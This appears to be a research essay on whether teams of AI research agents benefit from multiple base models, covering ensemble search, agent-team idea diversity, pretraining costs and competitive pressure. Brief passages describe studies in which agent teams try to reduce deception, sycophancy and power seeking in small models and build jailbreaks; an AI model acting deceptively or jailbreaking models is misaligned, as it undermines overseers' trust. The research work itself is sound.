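Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes the version for several models, which chooses a model at each step in the same way. It begins with a balanced mix and shifts toward whichever model is doing best on the problem. Sakana AI tested it on 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples and write a program that applies it. Each method had 250 model calls per puzzle. Asking OpenAI's o4-mini repeatedly solved 23% of the puzzles, and tree search with o4-mini alone solved 27.5%. Tree search with o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved just over 30%.

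Better search added more than the second and third base models did, which accounted for only a few of the extra puzzles solved. Equal numbers of calls also don't mean equal cost, because the three models have different prices. But some of the additional solutions did depend on combining models. On one puzzle that no model had solved alone, o4-mini produced a wrong program, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini used it as a hint to find a correct one.

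DeepSeek-R1 was weak by itself but still helped, unlike the weak models in Li and colleagues' mixtures. Sakana AI's method could run every program on the puzzle's examples, so a bad attempt wasted a call but didn't corrupt the final answer. But the examples were not enough to identify the right program. The 30% figure counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt was correct. When a simple rule picked two final answers, the three-model team solved only 19.2%. A mixed-base workforce could similarly lose much of its advantage if it finds better ideas but cannot recognize them.

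Sakana AI has since turned this approach into a product. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (Tang, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes Fugu, a language model trained to direct a team of other companies' models. Fugu decides which models to call for each part of a task and can call copies of itself, according to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*. The Decoder reports that early users have applied the stronger version to AI research and reproducing scientific papers.

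Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports that an upgrade that added newer models to the team improved results by up to 7.9 points, and that the team beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning tasks without using it. This is good evidence that a well-directed team can outperform a very strong single model. It is weaker evidence for mixing base models, which would be better tested by comparing the team with Fugu directing many copies of the team's best model. Wang and colleagues' mixture of models also beat a stronger model, GPT-4o, but Li and colleagues later did at least as well as the mixture by combining repeated answers from just one of its models.

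### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No experiment with language models appears to compare copies, fine-tunes of one base and separate bases on equal budgets. All the mixed-base teams above used finished models, so none had to spend part of its budget on a second pretraining run. Mustafa and colleagues came closest, with image classifiers, but they equalized only the fine-tuning. A fair test would give each team the same total budget for training and the same compute for answering. The team with two bases would then have to use weaker models, or do less post-training, than the team with one.

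Li and colleagues' specialists allow a rough comparison that ignores training costs. Alibaba made Qwen2-Math by training Qwen2 further on mathematical text, so those two models share a base, while DeepSeek-Coder has a different one. The table shows teams that took three answers from each of two models, scored on the equal mixture of general knowledge, code and mathematics:

| Proposers | Average accuracy of the two alone | Team | Gain |
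|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 and Qwen2-Math (one base) | 51.3% | 56.6% | 5.3 points |
| Qwen2 and DeepSeek-Coder (two bases) | 53.4% | 57.8% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen2-Math and DeepSeek-Coder (two bases) | 52.7% | 60.0% | 7.4 points |

Both two-base teams were more accurate than the single-base team, but their members were stronger to begin with. The single-base team improved on its members by more than one two-base team did and by less than the other. The largest gain came from pairing the mathematics specialist with the coding specialist, whose strengths overlap least, so the difference in skills may have mattered more than the difference in bases. That team was also the only one that used three models, because Qwen2 combined the answers for all three teams and was already a member of the other two.

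## What makes teams of AI research agents explore different ideas?

Agents with identical weights can explore quite different ideas if each starts from a different direction, but the variety may fade once they share results. Tests of voting and question answering don't measure how agents choose what to try next, which is part of a research agent's work. Most experiments with research agents have kept one base model and changed the instructions or the software around it. One study gave each agent in a team a different base model and usually got more varied research proposals, though how much more is uncertain.

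### Nine copies with and without assigned directions

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model can label the examples. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI smarter than themselves. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion. In the main task, the student judged which of two chat responses was better.

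The score for a training method is the share of the performance gap it recovers:

PGR = (s − s_weak)/(s_strong − s_weak).

Here s is the student's test result after training with the method, s_weak is the teacher's result, and s_strong is the student's result after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the student to 75% scores 0.75.

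Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent chose and ran its own experiments and shared its findings and code with the others.

Every agent on this team started with a different and deliberately vague direction. One was to try interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to consider weighting some training examples more than others. A second team of nine, which received no directions, quickly settled on similar ideas, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). It finished with a score a little under 0.69, almost three times the human score.

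To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families, such as data filtering, ensembles and self-training, in which the student learns from its own predictions. At each point they calculated the entropy of the agents' distribution across the families, using the same formula for H as in the effective channel count. The entropy is 0 when all nine agents work in the same family and 3.17 bits when each works in a different one. The agents without directions soon concentrated in a few families, especially self-training, much as Zhou and colleagues' four copies all settled on the same training data. The team with directions stayed more spread out.

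Agents running on the same weights found successful methods that worked in clearly different ways. One method searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that tracks the right answer (scoring 0.93). Another estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong on each example and used that to correct the labels (0.78). A third kept only the examples whose labels fitted the way the student grouped them (0.75).

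It is less certain that variety caused the higher score. There was only one team of each kind, and nine agents aren't nine independent trials when they read one another's findings. The directions also contained hints about what might work. Giving nine agents the whole list of directions, without assigning any, would help separate the effect of the hints from the effect of spreading out. Assignments can evidently restore much of the variety that copies lose, but Wen and colleagues didn't test a team with mixed base models or one with different fine-tunes, so a second base model might have added more.

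Detailed assignments from Claude worked less well. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, and the agents made much slower progress. The pool leaned heavily toward a few directions, again including self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. Many ideas also sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents wasted compute on them that they would otherwise have used elsewhere. A second base model might help write the list of directions, which takes far less compute than running the experiments.

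A developer can also keep a search varied by changing how ideas are selected. Evolutionary search repeatedly alters earlier ideas and tests the results, and it can favor neglected directions even when their scores are low. Wen and colleagues preferred to let the agents choose, because evolutionary search uses only the score. If an idea fails because one training setting was wrong, the search may drop the whole direction, while an agent can read the training logs, fix the setting and try again. They drew this lesson from development runs and did not test it at full scale.

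A high score on the chat task did not guarantee that a method would work elsewhere. Anthropic reports that the top-scoring method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code. The second method relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code. Wen and colleagues also tested one leading method, which corrected the teacher's labels, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect that their way of extracting the model's preferences was too simple, and they tested only this one method. But methods that rely on different features of a model can fail in different places, which is a reason to try several at full scale and not just the top scorer.

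### How a team loses its variety

A follow-up from August 2026 suggests that different starting points may not be enough to make agents explore different ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods, ran each for about half an hour, and shared the results on a forum and a leaderboard.

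Agents did about equally well whether they started from a human idea or chose their own direction, with 30 runs of each kind. The researchers had collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on each. All the agents in a run that started from a human idea were given the same one, so this comparison concerns the quality of the starting idea rather than the variety of ideas.

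A smaller experiment tested variety directly in teams working on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Seven teams had no human idea, seven shared one idea among their five agents, and seven gave each agent a different one. The teams with five ideas started with more variety, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea. These figures are equivalent to spreading methods evenly across 3.7 and 2.8 families, respectively. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were down to about 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families, and the teams with five ideas did no better than the rest.

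The human ideas came from outside the model, as a second base model's ideas would. If agents quickly drop such ideas for whichever approach leads a shared leaderboard, adding a second base model could have little effect on what the team explores. A second base model would have one advantage over a list of human ideas supplied at the start, because it would keep proposing and interpreting experiments throughout the run.

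It isn't clear why assigned directions kept the first team varied but not the teams in the follow-up. Agents shared findings in both, but those in the follow-up had also read the same survey of published methods, and each received a complete proposal instead of a vague direction. The task may have mattered too, because a team should converge if one family of methods is best.

The agents' methods were probably similar in part because the agents knew the same research literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor better responses over worse ones. Anthropic notes that the agents mostly settled on methods favored in the literature, which a second base model would probably know too. But the agents also adapted to their results. On two of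 the ten problems, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization partway through, once preference optimization was working better.

Convergence had no obvious downside. Across the ten main runs, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. Chen, Wen and Kirchner take this as a sign that the exploratory phase produces most of the progress, but any search that keeps its best result makes its largest gains early. If the scores of 150 methods were random draws from a normal distribution centered on zero, the best of the first quarter would average about 80% of the best overall, with no change in variety. The measured variety also declined only slightly on average during the runs, so the decline can't explain why progress slowed.

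Cutting off communication would keep agents from copying one another, but they might also miss useful results. A team working on sycophancy closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score without the forum and leaderboard, compared with 23.3% for a team that had them. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than this, so the difference may be due to chance.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also found a way to get less obvious ideas from agents with identical weights. In two further runs, a judge model rejected any proposal a researcher could have predicted from the literature. On a 100-point scale, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. The final scores matched or beat those of ordinary runs. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the novel method was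 much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy. Filtering proposals costs very little compared with pretraining, so a developer should try it before paying for a second base model.

### What too little variety costs

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (November 2025), Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues examined 11,000 attempts by AI agents at machine learning competitions. The competitions came from MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle contests in which an agent has to build and train a model. Each agent ran on one of six language models. It began with up to five plans, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the model architectures in those plans.

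Agents with more varied plans won more medals. Agents running on o3 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models averaged 3.5 different architectures in their first five plans, compared with 2.8 for agents running on three weaker models. But the correlation may exist only because stronger models both know more methods and carry them out better.

The software around a model also changed how varied its plans were. When agents ran on o3 with a program called AIDE, 70% of their first plans used one of two kinds of method, decision trees or convolutional networks. With the same model and another program, AIRA, the four most common kinds made up 68%.

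To test whether variety itself mattered, Audran-Reiss and colleagues reduced it in agents running on DeepSeek R1. Normally, the agents saw their earlier plans, and the prompt asked them to make each new plan different and to vary its complexity. In the low-variety version, the prompt asked for similar plans. The share of tasks in which an agent planned at most two architectures rose from 40% to 70%. On 22 competitions, the share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with a search that always builds on the best program so far, and by 8.4 points with one that sometimes returns to less promising programs.

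About half of this loss came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The low-variety agents kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 as well, but they had other plans to fall back on. Variety therefore helped partly by giving agents an alternative when they could not carry out a plan. This benefit should be smaller for today's agents, which are much better at writing and running code. The remaining loss of roughly 4 points could still come from the low-variety agents choosing worse ideas.

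The experiment shows that asking an agent for similar ideas does harm, but it doesn't show that more variety than usual would help. It also concerns the plans of one agent working alone, which can list five different architectures yet list the same five every time it runs. Variety between separate runs matters more for a large workforce.

### Giving each agent a different base model

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much research proposals varied between separate runs. In each run, a small team of agents discussed a topic in AI research and wrote a proposal. The researchers ran each setting 50 times on each of 20 topics. They scored each set of proposals with the Vendi score, which is 2 for two completely unrelated proposals. Experts who compared pairs of sets agreed with the score about which was more varied 87% of the time.

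Most teams had three agents running on one model, DeepSeek-V3. Teams told to act as first-year PhD students scored 2.76 on average, compared with 2.29 for teams in which a leader directed two collaborators and 2.20 for teams of senior experts from different fields. A leader seems to narrow the discussion by setting its terms. Later contributions had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening one, compared with 0.44 to the first speaker's opening one in the student teams. In a separate test without a leader, senior researchers produced slightly more varied proposals than junior ones, so seniority alone does not explain the lower scores.

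The researchers then gave the three agents base models from three different companies: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Team | Topics in the mixed test | Vendi score, one base | Vendi score, three bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior experts from different fields | 5 | 2.20 | 2.94 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 5 | 2.29 | 2.62 |
| First-year PhD students | 5 | 2.76 | 2.64 |
| First-year PhD students | 20 | 2.76 | 3.40 |

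In the tests on five topics, mixing base models raised variety by 34% among the senior experts and by 15% in the teams with a leader, although the second increase was not statistically significant. The student teams gained nothing. Chen, Tong and colleagues conclude that different base models help where the team's structure suppresses variety, and that teams of equals have little left to gain. Their larger test, on all 20 topics, contradicts the second conclusion, because mixing base models raised the variety of the student teams by almost a quarter, with an increase on 19 topics.

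The smaller test probably understated the benefit of mixing base models. It used 25 proposals per topic, while the single-base scores came from 50, and smaller sets tend to get lower Vendi scores because they have less room for rare ideas. Its average also covered five topics, while the single-base average covered 20. These limits also mean the test can't show whether structure still narrows ideas once the bases differ. The three kinds of mixed team did not differ significantly, but with so few topics the test could easily have missed a real effect.

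Even the size of the gain on 20 topics is uncertain, because single-base scores also changed a lot between experiments. Teams with a leader scored 2.29 at the usual temperature of 0.7, but 2.79 at both 0.3 and 1.0. Lowering the temperature should not make proposals more varied, so something else may have changed between the original and later runs. The mixed-base runs were also added later, and their gain of 0.65 is not much larger than this unexplained shift of 0.50. At a temperature of 1.0, three senior researchers without a leader scored 3.45 on DeepSeek-V3 alone, about the same as the mixed student teams. Choosing the right instructions and settings may therefore add as much variety as using two more base models.

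Adding agents on the same base model helped less than either change. Going from three agents to seven raised the average score by only 7%, from 3.09 to 3.32.

More varied proposals were not always better. The senior experts' proposals were the least varied, but a judge model rated them 8.5 out of 10 overall and 8.0 for novelty, compared with 7.9 and 6.5 for those of the single-base student teams. The students' proposals scored higher for workability, 8.0 to 6.4. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, which had also written the proposals, so its ratings may be biased toward its own habits. For the mixed-base teams, the researchers measured only variety. No agent carried out any of the proposed experiments, so it is unknown whether the extra ideas from different bases would have led to better results.

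## What does a second base model cost?

A second base model costs a leading developer much less than half its research budget. Training a recent frontier model probably takes a few hundred million dollars of computing, or a few billion for the largest ones, and the biggest developers now spend tens of billions a year. How much weaker the best available model would be depends mostly on what the developer gives up to pay for the second run. Splitting one pretraining budget between two base models would set both back by several months, while running slightly fewer experiments would weaken the best model far less.

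### What a developer pays for twice

Each base model needs its own pretraining run, post-training and evaluation, since the second model may have faults that the first model's tests don't cover. Serving two bases doesn't have to cost much more than serving one. A group of chips holds one set of weights and processes many requests at once, so a workforce large enough to keep two groups busy wastes little capacity by running a different base on each.

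Staff time is harder to price. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (which includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting results). Someone has to oversee a second run, but the run can reuse most of the code and research, as well as the data and the problems and graders for reinforcement learning. The developer can also abandon a weak second base before paying for its post-training because, as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss helps forecast how strong a model will be.

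A developer building a second base model saves the most by reusing the experiments from its first. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, argue that if most of the money goes into finding out what works, a competitor that learns this can repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. The same reasoning applies to a developer repeating its own work, because it already knows what works.

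But the more a second base reuses, the less it is likely to differ from the first. A rerun with the same data and settings differs only in its random seed, which gained Mustafa and colleagues' image classifiers about one point of accuracy. New data or a new architecture needs new experiments. If final runs take a share s of the compute for research and development (R&D), and the developer has to repeat a share e of its experiments, the second base costs

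s + e(1 − s)

of the R&D compute budget. With s at 10%, a plain rerun costs 10% of the budget, and a base that requires repeating a quarter of the experiments costs 32.5%.

### The price of a frontier run

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of that went to the final training runs of the models it released, including post-training. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. These shares cover every model a company released in the period, so one extra base would usually cost less. But they are rough estimates for 2024 and 2025, and heavier reinforcement learning may have raised them since.

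GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI estimates that the model's final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the middle values gives a cost of roughly $400 million.

Newer models have not always needed more compute. GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Kaplan's article on pacing the frontier gives the same figure. Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

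Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars with

cost = C/(F × u × 3600) × price per chip-hour,

where C is the number of operations, F is the chip's peak speed (9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second) and u is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. At a quarter of peak speed and $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take 112 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million. Their ranges for speed and price give anything from $120 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, because the model spends much of its time generating answers. If half the operations went to RL at a tenth of peak speed, the total would be about $390 million.

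Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run costing $225–390 million is two to four days of that spending. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, Epoch AI reports. Chip supply is not an obvious obstacle either. Finishing the same run in 90 days would occupy about 52,000 H100s, or 3% of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

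These comparisons make a second base look a little too cheap. The spending totals include the cost of serving customers, which a developer can't easily cut. McCandlish's figure covers only "most" Claude models, and a commenter on backslashN's post points out that the strongest ones may have used more compute. A second base as strong as those might need more too. At ten times the compute, it would cost $2.2–3.9 billion, or 6–10% of a year's spending at Anthropic's recent rate.

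A second base model would also take a lot of compute relative to what the AI workforce itself uses. AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If Anthropic's final runs take about a tenth of its R&D compute, as OpenAI's did, duplicating them would take nearly as much compute as the AI-driven research. A second base model will be easier to justify as AI does more of the research.

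### What happens if two bases share one pretraining budget?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer divides its usual pretraining compute equally between two bases. If algorithmic progress multiplies the efficiency of training by g each year, it makes up for the missing half in

12 × ln 2/ln g months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that g is about 6, which gives a lag of 4.6 months. The calculation assumes that both base models get equally good post-training, that data is plentiful, and that better algorithms help small and large training runs alike.

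The estimate of g is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, then used three families of Llama models to estimate how much the score rises with training compute. Depending on the family, g could be anywhere from 1 to 50. The lag would be 7.6 months if g were 3, and 2.1 months if it were 50. If g were 1, algorithms would not be improving and would never make up the difference.

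The loss of capability is easier to interpret than the lag. In Ho and colleagues' model, halving the compute always lowers the score by 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12. That is slightly less than the difference between o3 (2.51) and GPT-5 (2.65). Better algorithms and more compute were together raising frontier models' scores by 0.55 a year, so rivals whose compute was still growing would move 0.12 ahead in about 2.5 months. Progress has probably sped up since. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Faster progress shortens the lag but doesn't change the loss of capability.

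A small gap could still matter a great deal to a research workforce. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. A score of 2 means that a model reached the best human expert's result with half the experimental compute. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best attempts of 24 experts. Among frontier models, the score has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

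If that trend continues, researchers built on bases that lag by 4.6 months would need 2.9 times as much compute (2^(4.6/3)) to get the same results from their experiments, and those built on bases that lag by 2.5 months would need 1.8 times as much. In the earlier worked example, the best of 1,000 ideas from two equally good bases was as good as the best of 4,300 from one base, so a lag of this size could cancel much of the benefit of variety.

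These multiples may be too high. Newer models choose experiments better partly because of better post-training, which a half-size base could also receive. Sherburn found no acceleration in the models' final results, which doubled only every 14.6 months. By that measure, a 4.6-month lag would lower results by about 20%.

### Paying with fewer experiments

A developer can avoid most of this loss by giving both bases a full-size run and cutting back on experiments instead. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

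(labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Suppose the compute in this formula is what remains for experiments after the final runs. If final runs take 9.6% of the total, as at OpenAI in 2024, duplicating them reduces the remainder from 90.4% to 80.8%, a cut of 10.6%. Progress then slows by 1 − 0.894^0.45, or about 5%, equivalent to losing 18 days a year. By the same formula, progress would slow by 38% if every experiment became 2.9 times less efficient, and by 23% if every experiment became 1.8 times less efficient. So the premise that a second base model badly weakens the first holds if the two must share a fixed pretraining budget, but not if the developer can take compute from elsewhere.

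At a cost of 5%, a second base is worthwhile if the added variety makes experiments at least 12% or so more productive. The gain in the worked example was far larger, but that example used assumed correlations, and two fine-tunes of one base achieved over half of the gain. A second base with its own recipe requires a larger gain to be worthwhile. If it needs another tenth of the experiments, progress on the main line of research slows by about 10% and the required gain rises to 26%, although the developer would presumably learn something from those experiments too. The slowdown could also compound, because slower progress this year means weaker AI researchers next year.

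The developer could instead spend the money on more post-training, which has sometimes improved capability much more for the money. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures that Anthropic published for GPT-4.5, a new and much more expensive base. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than GPT-4o (0.876 vs. 0.904) but scored only 137 on a capability index, while post-training raised the GPT-4o base to 149. Epoch AI assumed that such post-training took only 1–30% as much compute as training the base. However, GPT-4.5 had not received the same training in reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how strong the new base could have become.

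### When data is scarcer than compute

Splitting a pretraining budget between two base models weakens both models only if a single larger run would have made better use of the compute. It may not if the developer is short of data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) write that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while pretraining compute grows about fourfold. They studied how best to use unlimited compute with only 200 million tokens of training data.

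The usual response is to train a larger model and show it the same text repeatedly. Beyond a certain point this made the models worse, because they began to memorize the text, and the loss never fell below about 3.75. Applying up to 30 times the normal weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, solved that problem. The loss then fell steadily as the models grew, and the fitted curve was

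L(N) = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Even an infinitely large model trained this way would therefore be stuck at 3.43.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues then trained several 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their random seeds, and averaged their predictions for each next token. Three of these models together reached a loss below 3.43. The estimated limit was 3.27 with infinitely many models, or 3.17 if the models were also infinitely large. The standard method would have needed about five times as much data to reach 3.17. One theory they cite for the improvement is that text contains many clues to what comes next, and each network learns to rely on only some of them.

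The result doesn't show that splitting a pretraining budget is always better. Even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models did worse than one very large model. The models were also all tiny. Each trained on the full dataset many times, so the method uses much more compute per token than an ordinary run. It's unclear whether frontier developers are short enough of data to benefit. The small amount of compute that recent Claude models needed could mean that larger runs offered poor returns, or just that Anthropic found better algorithms.

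A developer that did pretrain several models for this reason could get a second base for its workforce at almost no extra pretraining cost. But it might not keep the models separate. Kim, Kotha and colleagues also had eight models generate text, then trained a single new model on a mix of that text and the original data. The new model kept 83% of the improvement and needed an eighth as much compute to run. One such model is clearly cheaper to serve to customers than eight, and a research workforce would benefit from the originals only if the developer post-trained them too.

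### Cheaper routes to a second base

Several options cost less than a new full-size base model. No experiment compares them directly, so the ratings for variety are judgments based on evidence about shared mistakes and fine-tuning.

| Route | Extra training cost | Likely variety | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New full-size base, for comparison | A full pretraining run and post-training | Moderate, higher with different data | Fewer experiments |
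| Branch from an early checkpoint | The rest of the pretraining run and post-training | Low to moderate | Shares everything learned before the split |
| Older base kept in use | Post-training only | Low to moderate | Falls behind the newest base |
| Smaller second base as a reviewer | About a tenth of a full run, for a tenth of the compute | Moderate | May miss difficult mistakes |
| Open-weight model | Post-training only | Moderate to high | Usually weaker than the frontier |
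| Other developers' models | None, but a fee for every token | High by comparison | Secrecy and contract terms |

A developer can branch a second model from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. If the split comes after 60% of pretraining, the second branch costs 40% as much as a full run. Splitting early and then training on different data should give the most variety, since a late split probably leaves both branches in the same valley of the loss landscape. Late branches still differ, though. Kim, Kotha and colleagues took a finished Llama base model with 3 billion parameters and continued its pretraining several times on the same 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One branch averaged 35.8% across three mathematics tests. Averaging the predictions of two branches raised the score to 38.8%, of four to 40.4% and of eight to 40.6%, even though the branches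 differed only by chance.

How long an older base stays useful depends on how fast pretraining improves. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, yet their scores on the capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Anthropic could therefore have kept a base competitive through that period with post-training alone. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026, which suggests that bases now go out of date sooner.

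A smaller second base model is a cheap source of independent review, but the harm from its extra mistakes could outweigh the benefit of its independence. In Ho and colleagues' model, cutting compute to a tenth lowers the capability score by 0.39, which equals about eight months of frontier progress at the 2025 rate. Training the reviewer on the main model's answers would close some of that gap for little money, but the reviewer would also learn many of the main model's mistakes, which a second base is meant to avoid.

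A lab pays nothing for pretraining if it uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain, and the model comes from another company's data and staff. Frontier capabilities typically reach open models in less than a year, according to Epoch AI. Some of these models may be less independent of Claude than they look. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, and a report by Andon Labs that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. They give the GLM-5 report little weight, since a model can pick up that habit from AI-generated text on the web. Anthropic would still have reason to check how many of Claude's mistakes such a model shares before relying on it to catch them.

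If a developer rents other companies' models, the contracts may rule out the most valuable uses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had terms that restrict the use of their services to develop competing models, and an AI research workforce exists largely to develop such models. The developer might be allowed to use a rival's model to review ordinary software, but need a special agreement to use that model to propose training methods or judge their results.

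## Do competition and a fast takeoff push developers toward one base model?

Competition does push developers toward one base model, most clearly when compute for pretraining is scarce. Google gave up separate model-building efforts partly for this reason, and many developers now train specialists from one base and then turn them back into a single model. A fast takeoff would increase the pressure because a new base takes months to train. But it would also make the research workforce far larger, and its members would repeat more of one another's work, so variety would be more valuable. Which effect is larger depends on how much duplicated work a second base would prevent, and nobody has measured that.

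### Google's single effort

Several groups at Google used to train their own large models. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, told the podcast Latent Space that the Google Brain team was working on language models, other groups on models that also handle images, and DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had its own models, Chinchilla and Flamingo. Dean wrote a one-page memo saying "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources" and proposing one model that would be good at everything. He calls the memo the origin of Gemini.

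Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, which Fortune (2023) described as its latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Dean as saying that the merger gave the company a better set of ideas and let it "pool the compute" for one large effort. On the podcast, a host recalled a former manager at both companies saying that OpenAI had been willing to bet everything on one project while Google gave everyone a compute quota, and Dean somewhat agreed.

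This is the clearest known case of competition reducing the number of bases, but it differs from the choice facing a developer with an AI research workforce. Google's separate models came from separate organizations, and nobody had planned them as a source of variety. Dean also complained that having separate models divided Google's best people, whereas one team could train a second base with mostly the same code. And a frontier run may now cost only what a leading developer spends on compute in a few days, so a second run need not leave the first short of compute.

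Google still develops Gemini as a single effort. When Dean left the company in 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini's development. Google has also replaced some specialized systems with its general model. For one International Mathematical Olympiad, it translated problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and used a separate model for geometry. A year later it used a single model, close to the one it sells but with more computing time. Dean expects general models to beat specialized ones in most cases. For exceptions, such as a robotics model, he would train a good base further on data from the relevant field. OpenAI also made several generations of models from GPT-4o's base, according to SemiAnalysis.

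### Specialists trained back into one model

Developers do make specialists, but many of them treat the specialists as a stage in building one model. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its method in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It takes one base and makes a separate expert for each field, such as mathematics, coding or agent work, with supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. A single student model then learns from all the experts through on-policy distillation. The student answers a question in its own words, and the expert in that field gives the probabilities it would have assigned to each next token. Training brings the student's probabilities p closer to the expert's probabilities q by reducing

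Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)),

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens v. The student pays a heavy penalty for writing what the expert never would, but only a mild one for dropping one of two approaches that the expert uses equally often. Distillation can therefore pass on an expert's skill without all of its variety.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had more than ten such teachers, and lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 among other models made in related ways. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes turning twelve specialists into one model, and *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Omni as further examples.

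A model that combines several specialists can be nearly as good as each of them in its own field. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six specialists from one checkpoint of a Qwen model, for tasks such as general reasoning, following instructions and interpreting images. The starting model averaged 70.1 across the six fields, and the specialists averaged 73.7, each tested in its own field. The combined model averaged 73.6, which recovers 97% of the gain. It beat the image specialist and was less than a point behind each of the other five. A developer that only wants the skills therefore has little reason to keep six models in service.

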